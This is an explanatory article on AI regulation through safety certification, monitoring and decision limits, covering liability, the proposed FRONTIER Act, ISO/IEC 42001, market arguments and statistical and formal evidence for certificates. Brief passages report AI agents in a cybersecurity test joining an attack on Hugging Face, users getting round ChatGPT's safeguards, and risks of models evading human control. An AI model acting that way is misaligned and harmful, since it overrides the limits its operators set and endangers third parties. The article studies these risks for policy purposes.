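# Regulating AI through safety certification, continuous monitoring and limits on autonomous decisions

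## The three instruments and the problem they address

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, technical standards and official procedures that try to limit the harm it can do. Most proposals draw on three instruments. A government can require certification or approval, which means somebody has to show that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it. It can require monitoring to find faults while the system is in use. And it can restrict the decisions the system may take without a person's agreement. The alternative, which is much older than computers, is to let companies release what they like and have courts make them pay for the harm they cause.

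An imaginary case helps distinguish the three instruments. A home insurer wants software that decides claims. A customer sends photographs of a storm-damaged roof, and the software compares them with the policy and either pays or refuses the claim.

### What the rules apply to

An AI model is a trained program, such as a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, data and instructions that make it usable for a task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Filters that block harmful requests are also part of the system, so two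 products built on the same model can differ a good deal in safety.

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with little or no human input between them. Developers make one by connecting a model to tools such as memory, a web browser or the controls of a computer. The insurer's software would be an agent if it ordered an inspection, wrote to the customer and transferred the money by itself, but not if it only recommended a payment to an employee.

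Lawmakers also have to choose which companies each duty applies to. The developer (in EU law, the provider) builds a model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. The claims software could easily involve three companies: one trained the model, another built the claims system around it, and the insurer runs it. Only the company that trained the model knows what went into the training, and only the insurer sees how many refusals its staff later reverse. A duty placed on the wrong company requires evidence that the company does not have. Some duties apply only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them.

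### Liability as the alternative

Liability applies after harm has occurred. Someone who has suffered a loss sues and proves that the defendant caused it, usually through carelessness. The court awards damages, and other companies take more care to avoid paying damages themselves. This may be enough for many uses of AI. If the claims software rejects a claim for a roof that the policy plainly covers, the customer can sue the insurer under the contract, and nobody has to find out why the software made the error. But a customer who is $300 short probably won't sue, so software that makes the same small error ten thousand times may never lead to a lawsuit.

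Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors in the choice between liability and safety regulation: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a company could pay in full for the harm, whether it would be sued at all, and what each system costs to administer. Knowledge and cost often favour liability, because companies usually know their own products best and liability costs little to administer until someone is harmed. The case against relying on liability for AI rests mainly on the risk that a company could not pay in full or would not be sued, and also on the fact that some harm is irreversible.

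Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. Suppose a developer has $50 million in assets and runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 million but the developer's expected loss by only $250,000, so a developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

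Compulsory insurance is a partial remedy. In the same example, an insurer that covered the whole harm would have to charge at least $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it, which makes the safeguard worth buying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against debts it will never pay. The paper describes studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that companies behave this way and that compulsory insurance can improve matters. The remedy assumes that insurers can price the risk, but they have little evidence about a kind of accident that has never happened.

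Harm caused by AI can also be hard to trace to its source. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) discusses a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry turning across its path. The sensors may have missed the trailer, or the software may have failed to tell its white side from a bright sky, mistaken it for an overhead sign, or recognised it too late to stop. Tesla itself remained unsure. A plaintiff has to pay experts to choose between such explanations, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a study of AI that gives legal help, concludes that the expense often stops people from suing.

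Irreversible harm is the main worry about frontier models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, are concerned with models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon or could evade human control. Damages after such an event would come too late for most of the people affected. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, suits many ordinary harms from AI, but considers it a weak way to govern the development of frontier models. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, finds it unsurprising that American and European lawmakers turned to regulating risk in advance, given the problems AI creates for liability.

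Dickinson (2026) disputes this in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general legal principles adapt to new technology better than rules written for it. Defamation law, for instance, already covers a chatbot that falsely accuses a mayor of bribery, because liability depends on publication and fault, not on whether a human wrote the words. When nobody can find the fault inside an opaque system, judges can apply other doctrines. Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm without proof of carelessness. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence, and the defendant then has to prove that it took care. Plaintiffs used this doctrine in the 2010s in litigation over Toyotas that suddenly accelerated.

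Dickinson also uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to illustrate the risk of writing rules early. The US Congress passed the Act in 1986 against people who broke into government computers, and ten years later extended it to practically every computer on the internet. Once every office worker had such a computer, employers and prosecutors could use this anti-hacking law over breaches of workplace computer policy. The Supreme Court did not settle the matter until 2021, by six votes to three.

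These doctrines solve much of the problem of proof. They don't help when a company cannot pay, because strict liability increases what it owes without increasing its assets. Dickinson would have victims who cannot prove a claim rely on their own private insurance, which compensates them but gives the developer no reason to be careful. The argument for adaptable liability is therefore strong for harms that are frequent, moderate in size and reasonably easy to attribute, as most wrongly refused insurance claims are, but much weaker for rare and very large harms.

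Rules set in advance also miss some harms. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that even a sophisticated list of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system. Some liability must therefore remain for these harms. The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, partly because people harmed by AI find it hard to obtain evidence, but it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability.

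### Before release, during use, at each decision

Certification takes place before release. An assessor might run the claims software on several thousand old claims that experienced staff have already decided, count the wrong refusals, and check whether it refuses some groups of customers more often than others with similar damage. If the results meet the standard, the assessor issues a certificate for that version and that kind of claim. With approval, by contrast, a public authority decides, and release without its permission is unlawful.

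Monitoring begins when the system starts handling real customers. The insurer records each decision and tracks, for example, the share of refusals that its staff reverse on appeal. If that share rises from 3 per cent to 12 per cent, something has changed and somebody has to investigate. If the system causes, or nearly causes, a defined kind of harm, an incident report is sent to an authority so that other insurers using the same software can learn of it.

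A limit on decision scope applies to every decision the software makes. The insurer, or a law, might let it pay claims of up to $5,000 alone but require an employee to confirm every refusal. Such a limit is attractive because nobody has to know in advance how the software will fail. However, staff must spend time on every refusal, including the great majority that were correct.

Suppose a hailstorm causes a type of damage that was absent from the test claims, and the software classifies it as ordinary wear. The certificate, though accurate, does not prevent this error. Monitoring will reveal it, but only after some customers have received wrong refusals. The employee who must confirm each refusal could catch the first one, provided they look at the photographs. Limits on scope can miss errors too. If the software overpays on thousands of small claims, no employee sees any of them, and the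 insurer has to rely on testing or monitoring to detect the problem.

### The pacing problem

Technology changes faster than law, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) describes the causes of delay in the United States. Before making a rule, a federal agency must prepare a regulatory analysis, obtain approval from a White House office and invite public comment. By the time the rule takes effect, the product may have already caused harm or become obsolete. Agencies also expect a lawsuit over each rule, so they draft defensively and are reluctant to reopen finished rules, a condition known as ossification.

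The gap is unusually wide for AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the software tasks AI agents can complete double in complexity about every seven months. At that rate, a rule that takes two years to make will apply to agents that can complete tasks about eleven times as complex as when drafting began. Evidence of harm accumulates more slowly than capabilities grow. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

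One response is to legislate by standard instead of by rule. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Drivers can follow the rule easily, but lawmakers have to settle its content in advance and revise it when conditions change. The standard needs less revision, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until a court decides. Dickinson considers this flexibility an advantage of the courts.

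But courts are slow as well. Scherer observes that judges cannot develop the law on a new technology until someone it has injured sues, and that a state's highest court may then take years to settle the question for that state alone. The pacing problem is therefore a poor reason to prefer liability to regulation in general, but it matters more when choosing between regulatory instruments. A certificate refers to one version of a system, which the developer may replace within months. A duty to monitor carries over to the next version, and a $5,000 ceiling on automatic payments works the same way whatever model the insurer installs.

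### Where the proposals came from

All of this has precedents outside computing. Manufacturers must show that many kinds of products meet safety requirements before selling them. Medicines regulators require trials and approve a drug for stated uses. Aviation investigators publish accident reports so that the whole industry can learn from them. The early proposals for AI borrowed freely from these fields and differed mainly in what should happen to a developer that had no certificate.

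Scherer would let companies offer AI systems without certification at their own risk. A new agency would examine source code and test results and run its own tests, and it could certify a system for certain settings only. The developer of a certified system would pay damages only if a plaintiff proved negligence. Everyone who developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover the full sum from any of them. If the companies behind a certified system were insolvent, a public fund would pay. The scheme uses liability to encourage certification, but a company with too few assets to pay damages would still have little to fear from liability if it skipped certification.

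Tutt wanted a firmer barrier, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. It would be illegal to sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms without an agency's approval. The agency could limit how an algorithm is used, for example by approving a self-driving program only for motorways, and could penalise use outside those limits. Critics doubted the model from the start, and their doubts have lasted. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of an agency that comes to serve the industry it regulates.

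After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, attention moved from particular products to general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a six-month halt to the largest AI experiments, then in April published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which asked for compulsory certification of high-risk systems by accredited outside auditors before deployment, and strict liability for developers. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to a regulator, and enforcement, possibly through licensing. They wanted developers to assess risks before deployment and again when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged. They thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough.

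The steps that followed were still largely voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but it does not stop the company from releasing a model.

In 2025 and 2026 the debate turned towards checks that a company can fail. By February 2026 a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some voluntary practices into legal requirements. The EU's AI Act provides for conformity assessment of high-risk systems before sale. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules. Much of the argument now concerns who should do the checking. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into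 technical ones quickly enough, and that industry should not make the value judgements in their place. They propose that private regulators, licensed by government, compete to provide oversight.

Fathom, which campaigns for independent certification, wants private bodies to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. The developer could then use the certificate as a defence if sued. Fathom argues, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, that a jury looking back over ten years of a developer's decisions is a poor source of good industry practice. The proposal is close to the bargain Scherer proposed in 2016, but with private assessors instead of a public agency.

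## What a certificate of "safe AI" claims

A certificate is an assessor's formal statement that a named thing met a named standard at a given time, and it is valid for a set period. Suppose the company that built the insurer's claims software advertises it as "certified safe AI". A buyer who asks for the details might learn that a private testing firm examined version 3.2, on storm damage to roofs only, against a limit of 4 per cent wrong refusals, and that the certificate lapses after a year. The certificate does not cover version 3.3, floods, or whether the software keeps customers' photographs private.

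Large suppliers sometimes publish which of their products each certificate covers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a table of products and security and privacy standards, with a tick where the assessment covered that product's controls. The buyer of a product without a tick gets no assurance from a certificate the company earned for another product.

A standard alone is not enough to certify a system. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes certification as the last step in a sequence. A law requires, for example, that AI be fair. A standard turns this into specific requirements, a procedure sets out how to test each one, and assessors use tools and metrics to measure the results. Without the procedure, two competent assessors can test the same system in different ways and reach opposite results.

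ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, write standards but do not certify anyone. The assessor is usually a private firm accredited by another body. Oracle, for example, obtained its AI certificate from Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board.

### Licences, audits, ratings and self-declarations

Unlike a licence, which is a form of government approval, a certificate is not needed to sell a product unless a law or a customer requires it.

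An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria, and it need not end in a pass or a fail. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). But the law sets no maximum level of bias, so an employer can lawfully use a tool with a poor audit result.

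What a certificate claims also depends on the standard the auditor uses. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill on frontier models that Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, separates two examinations. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. The very largest would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government, to judge at least every six months whether the framework and the safeguards were adequate. King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the first task to checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, and the second to judging whether its arguments are sound. A developer that followed a weak framework could pass the first examination every year.

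Under the bill, the IVO's lead assessor would certify that the report is accurate and complete, and that the IVO was qualified, free of conflicts of interest and in compliance with the regulations. This certification would not mean that the safeguards were adequate, and a reader would have to consult the report to find that out.

Unlike a simple pass, a rating places a system on a scale, which gives a company some reason to improve beyond the minimum. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published a procedure for rating the fairness of AI systems, and LEED, a scheme for green buildings, awards four levels.

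In a self-declaration, the maker assesses its own system. Axios (2023) obtained a draft bill by Senator John Thune under which companies would have tested and certified their own high-impact AI systems, and the US Commerce Department could have taken them to court if they failed to correct violations. Thune's office preferred self-certification to licensing because it would create fewer bottlenecks, but it would also give companies a strong incentive to pass their own systems.

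### Products, management systems and people

The AI certificates that technology companies announce often cover a management system, meaning the way a company organises its work on AI. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates.

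Assessors can also certify products and people. A product certificate concerns the behaviour of a particular system, while a certificate for a person shows that they passed an examination or completed training. Auditors need credentials as well, and a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against 42001. In January 2026 the UK's national accreditation service accredited its first such body, the British Standards Institution.

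A company can hold a valid management certificate and sell an unsafe product. The maker of the claims software, for example, might have a responsible executive, a monthly safety meeting and a risk register that lists wrong refusals as a known risk. At the meeting, managers might discuss this risk, accept that the software will refuse 15 per cent of valid claims because a fix would delay the next release, and record their reasons. An auditor might well find that the company identifies risks, assigns them to people and documents its decisions.

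A frontier AI developer can also be certified and still have a serious failure. OpenAI says its 42001 management system covers its consumer and business products and models. In July 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a congressman responded by seeking new rules on containing models. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about recent security incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of this implies that the auditors made a mistake, because they had certified only that there was an orderly process for managing risk.

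Publicity tends to blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a model. IBM announced that the certificate for the management system of its Granite models "applies to IBM Granite language models". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs* reported Anthropic's view that its certificate signified a commitment to AI safety. Neither statement is false, but a hurried buyer could take either to mean that someone had tested the model and found it safe.

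### What "safe" can mean

No useful system is free of risk, so certifying one as safe can only mean that its risk is acceptable for a stated use. Software that wrongly refuses 3 per cent of cases may be acceptable for roof insurance claims when an employee reviews each refusal, but not for deciding who receives emergency surgery. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there are at least four ways to do it.

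One way to define "safe" is to set a maximum probability of harm. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) includes a chart that divides risks by how often an accident might happen and how many people it would kill. Some combinations are acceptable and others unacceptable. Those in between fall in a region called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", where the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. A numerical limit protects everyone equally, and a company knows it in advance. But the probability is hard to estimate for AI because a developer, unlike a railway, has no long record of accidents from which to estimate the chance of a first catastrophe.

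Even industries with a lot of data sometimes define safety in words rather than numbers. The US nuclear regulator must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) aims to connect this phrase to measurable quantities of risk. A survey for the California Public Utilities Commission found that regulators often set the baseline and companies then add their own limits.

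Another possible standard is that the system be no worse than a competent human. This is easy to explain and often easy to test, since the insurer can compare the software with its staff. But an average can hide a pattern. Suppose the staff wrongly refuse 4 per cent of valid claims and the software only 3 per cent. If the staff's errors are scattered but all of the software's errors concern tiled roofs, which make up a tenth of the claims, then owners of tiled roofs face a 30 per cent error rate even though the software makes fewer errors overall. For some risks there is also no sensible human comparison, since nobody employs a person to do what the system does, such as answer millions of strangers' questions about pathogens.

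A third standard requires the developer to use the state of the art, meaning the best methods available. The FRONTIER Act includes an element of this by requiring a developer's framework to explain how it incorporates widely accepted practices. The standard becomes stricter as methods improve, without new legislation, but it sets no absolute level of safety. If no developer yet knows how to keep a certain kind of agent under control, a developer can meet the standard with an agent it cannot control.

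The fourth claim is that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is attractive because a regulator that considers only risk will tend to refuse things that would have done more good than harm. Libus, a lawyer writing about nuclear power, argues that US reactor licensing pursues even the most remote risks while ignoring the benefits of new reactors, unlike the Environmental Protection Agency's regulation of hazardous air pollutants.

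### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The FRONTIER Act adopts the fourth standard. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that this is the benchmark for the IVOs. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

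On this reading, the definition lets a developer impose more danger the more useful its model is. In an invented example, a model has anticipated benefits of $20 billion a year and a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the accident would cost $100 billion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The model passes because its benefits are twenty times larger. It would still pass if the chance of the accident were 19 per cent a year.

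A model can also meet the definition even if the developer could make it safer at little cost. For example, if a safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the 1 per cent risk, it would reduce the expected harm by $500 million. An ALARP rule would require the developer to adopt it, but the model would be acceptable without it under the bill's definition alone.

The bill does not require assessors to do the sum this way. It requires only that they consider probability and magnitude, so an IVO could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for assessments. But the protection would then come from the regulations and the assessor's judgement, and two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same model without either misreading the law.

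Certification also raises the question of who weighs benefits to some people against risks to others. The developer's shareholders and customers receive much of the benefit, but someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model. Benefit-cost analysis traditionally adds up everyone's gains and losses, and a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The White House's *SFBCA Annual Report 2023* (2023), from a federal subcommittee on benefit-cost analysis, lists the distribution of effects and effects that are hard to express in money among the areas where official practice needs further work.

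Under the bill, a government official would approve each IVO's methods when licensing it, and the developer would choose which licensed IVO weighed its model's risks against its benefits. The public could comment on the general regulations, but the people at risk from a particular model would have no part in judging it. A better definition would cap the risk to third parties and weigh benefits only below that cap. This would sometimes block a model whose total benefits exceeded its risks, and Libus's complaint about reactors would apply to this definition.

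For now the definition has no legal force. The House referred the bill to two committees. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it was unclear after the November elections what form congressional action on AI would take.

### The market argument for certification

The usual reason for expecting a certificate to make AI safer, even when no law requires one, comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons". Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and buyers cannot tell which is which. A buyer will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so mostly bad cars remain, and the price falls further.

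Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, apply this reasoning to AI. Their case for independent certification has three main steps:

1. Buyers cannot see how safe an AI system is.
2. A credible certificate would let them recognise the safer systems and reward their makers.
3. Makers would therefore invest in safety.

The first premise is plausible. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73 per cent thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and covers only investors, though customers are unlikely to be better informed. Voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem either. A company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful material to plaintiffs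 and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids doing so, and buyers cannot verify what either publishes.

Buyers might not care about safety even if they could see it, since many choose on price, convenience, speed or brand. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept this and argue that certificates must therefore be built into organisations' decisions, through means such as procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks. They cite the precedent of SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law made it compulsory, but it spread once large corporate customers began to require it from suppliers. The precedent is encouraging, but it is a rather easy case because a company that demands SOC 2 is protecting its own data.

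The second premise depends on the assessment's accuracy. For example, an assessment of 1,000 AI systems, 10 per cent of them unsafe, might fail 70 per cent of the unsafe systems and 5 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before assessment | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Fail | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Receive a certificate | 30 | 855 | 885 |

The label "certified safe" is wrong for 30 of the 885 certified systems, or about 3.4 per cent. Certification is still valuable, because it cuts a buyer's risk by about two thirds. If 40 per cent of systems were unsafe before assessment, about 17 per cent of those certified by the same assessment would be unsafe. Repeat attempts also make the certificate less reliable. If every maker that fails may try once more, and the second result is independent of the first, the unsafe share of certified systems rises from 3.4 to 5.4 per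 cent.

A certificate can reward safety even if the assessment sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose an unsafe system would cost its buyer $100,000. The buyer's expected loss is $10,000 from an unassessed system and about $3,400 from a certified one, so the certificate is worth up to $6,600 to the buyer. A maker that turns an unsafe system into a safe one raises its chance of passing from 30 to 95 per cent. With 100 such customers, it could spend up to about $430,000 on the improvement and still expect to profit. Buyers need a reason to believe the error rates, which depend on the quality of the test evidence and the assessor's honesty.

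Existing marks provide little information about safety. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten AI governance instruments from public documents. They gave ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for assurance but "none" for both real-world impact and market signalling. The only "strong" for market signalling went to the Digital Trust Label, a consumer mark from the Swiss Digital Initiative. These scores are the judgement of people who advocate a new kind of certificate. CEPA takes nearly the opposite view of 42001, calling it "AI's first global trust mark" because nervous corporate customers value it. Both views can be right, since the certificate may help a company win contracts without giving the customer a way to compare the safety of two products. The number of schemes adds to the confusion. Faveri and colleagues find that companies are unsure which standards to follow and which assessors to hire.

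The third premise has the most serious weakness. In the calculation above, the maker earned a reward because the buyer would have borne the $100,000 loss. When an insurer buys claims software, wrong refusals mostly harm its policyholders and may even save the insurer money. An insurer that cares only about its own costs would pay nothing for a certificate showing few wrong refusals. The same applies to a frontier model that could help somebody make a weapon, since most of the victims would not be the maker's customers or anyone else who could reward it for being careful.

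Supporters have two replies. One is to certify outcomes for everyone a system affects, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose, which would at least make policyholders' losses visible. The other is to attach legal consequences to the certificate. Supporters see certification as a complement to law, which sets the minimum, and point to Connecticut, which created a pilot programme for IVOs in June 2026. Visibility alone will not deter a buyer who profits from the harm, so the second reply matters more. The case for certifying against harm to third parties therefore depends on a legal duty or liability, while the market argument mainly supports certificates for risks that buyers bear themselves.

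## What evidence can support a safety certificate

An assessor who certifies an AI system can rely on test results, mathematical proof, or a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence. How much evidence is enough depends on what is being certified. Almost no mistakes on a few hundred old cases is enough to show that the insurer's software wrongly refuses fewer than 4 per cent of valid claims. But no practical number of tests could show that a system has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster.

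### Counting failures

The simplest evidence is a long run of trials without a failure. Let p be the probability that the system fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

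(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the claims software handles 3,000 valid claims without a wrong refusal, the bound is one in 1,000. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would still pass one time in twenty by chance.

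In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years.

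That is the best case, because it assumes the cars kill no one. If they killed people 20 per cent less often than human drivers do, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement with 95 per cent confidence. Detecting an improvement of only 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

Common harms are far easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match that rate. The same fleet could drive that far in two months. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules designed to change as data arrive. Waymo has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, Fortune reported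 in November 2026, but its cars had to drive them on public roads.

### Statistical certification with RoMA

A tester can sometimes get by with fewer trials by measuring how close a system comes to failing. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) does this for neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certification procedure based on it. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate, ε, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. Then the developer tests the system against those two values, and nobody needs to see inside the network. For an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, the test works as follows:

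1. The tester takes a photograph in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian and makes many randomly altered copies, all within ε.
2. The network gives every possible answer a confidence score for each copy. The tester records the highest score that any wrong answer received.
3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the tester rescales them mathematically and checks again.
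4. From the curve, the tester calculates the probability that a random alteration would push a wrong answer over the threshold for failure.
5. The tester repeats all this for many randomly chosen photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

Assuming that scores follow a bell curve reduces the amount of testing needed. If wrong answers in testing usually score about 0.1 and never more than 0.3, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often one would exceed 0.5 without ever seeing it happen. But the estimate depends on the shape of the curve's extreme tail, where the tester has no data.

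Levy and Perl report that RoMA's probabilities were within 1 per cent of the exact ones on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In another check, researchers added random typing errors to text for a language model. The scores often failed the test for normality, so RoMA could offer no formal guarantee, but its estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth.

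That is good accuracy for a failure rate of about 6 per cent, but it is little help with the rate of one in a billion per hour that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation for their braking example. An error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. The sampling margin is an even bigger obstacle. For 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100)/2t² photographs for a margin of t, which is about 23,000 for a margin of 1 per cent and about 2.3 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion. Nobody could complete a test that large. The braking example is only an illustration and includes no results from a real car.

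RoMA is therefore better suited to moderate failure rates. The proposal's first stage may be more valuable, since it requires an authority to state publicly, before any testing, how much risk it accepts.

### When test results mislead

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 test claims come from only 30 roofs, each photographed 100 times, and the software gets all the photographs of a given roof right or all of them wrong. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

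Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the failure rates of redundant components, such as backup systems, multiply only when the failures are independent. If two filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000, and their misses are independent, together they would miss one in a million. But if both filters use the same model, they may well miss the same requests.

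Test conditions also have to match real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles driven before that change would be weak evidence of safety after it. A RoMA certificate does not apply outside ε, and even inside it, random sampling can miss a narrow band of dangerous inputs. Levy and Perl propose a monitor in the car that detects conditions outside the certified range and switches to a cautious fallback.

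Random tests are least informative about deliberate attacks. If one input in a billion causes a failure, ordinary users will rarely hit it, but an attacker who finds it can enter it a thousand times a day. RoMA does not cover deliberate attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Developers therefore also hire red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave. If they find no weakness, that is useful evidence, but no formula converts it into a failure rate, because attackers do not choose inputs at random.

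### Formal proof and "guaranteed safe AI"

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including the ones an attacker would choose. Engineers express the program and the required property in a logical language, and a computer checks each step of the proof that the program has the property. Researchers have done this for a small collision-avoidance network, but Levy and Perl consider the method unworkable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons.

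Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way round this called guaranteed safe AI. Nobody needs to understand the AI system itself as long as something checks its outputs before they take effect. Their design has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the outputs affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

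The claims software shows why a world model is necessary. An engineer can prove from the program alone that the software never pays more than the policy limit, since the payment and the limit are both numbers inside the computer. To prove that it never refuses a customer whose roof a storm damaged, the engineer would need a mathematical account of how storms, roofs and cameras produce photographs. If that account is wrong, the software could still refuse such a customer, even if the proof contains no errors.

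The main objection to relying on formal proofs is that they apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, as Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. For example, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory proved that the software on the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing as a whole, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission.

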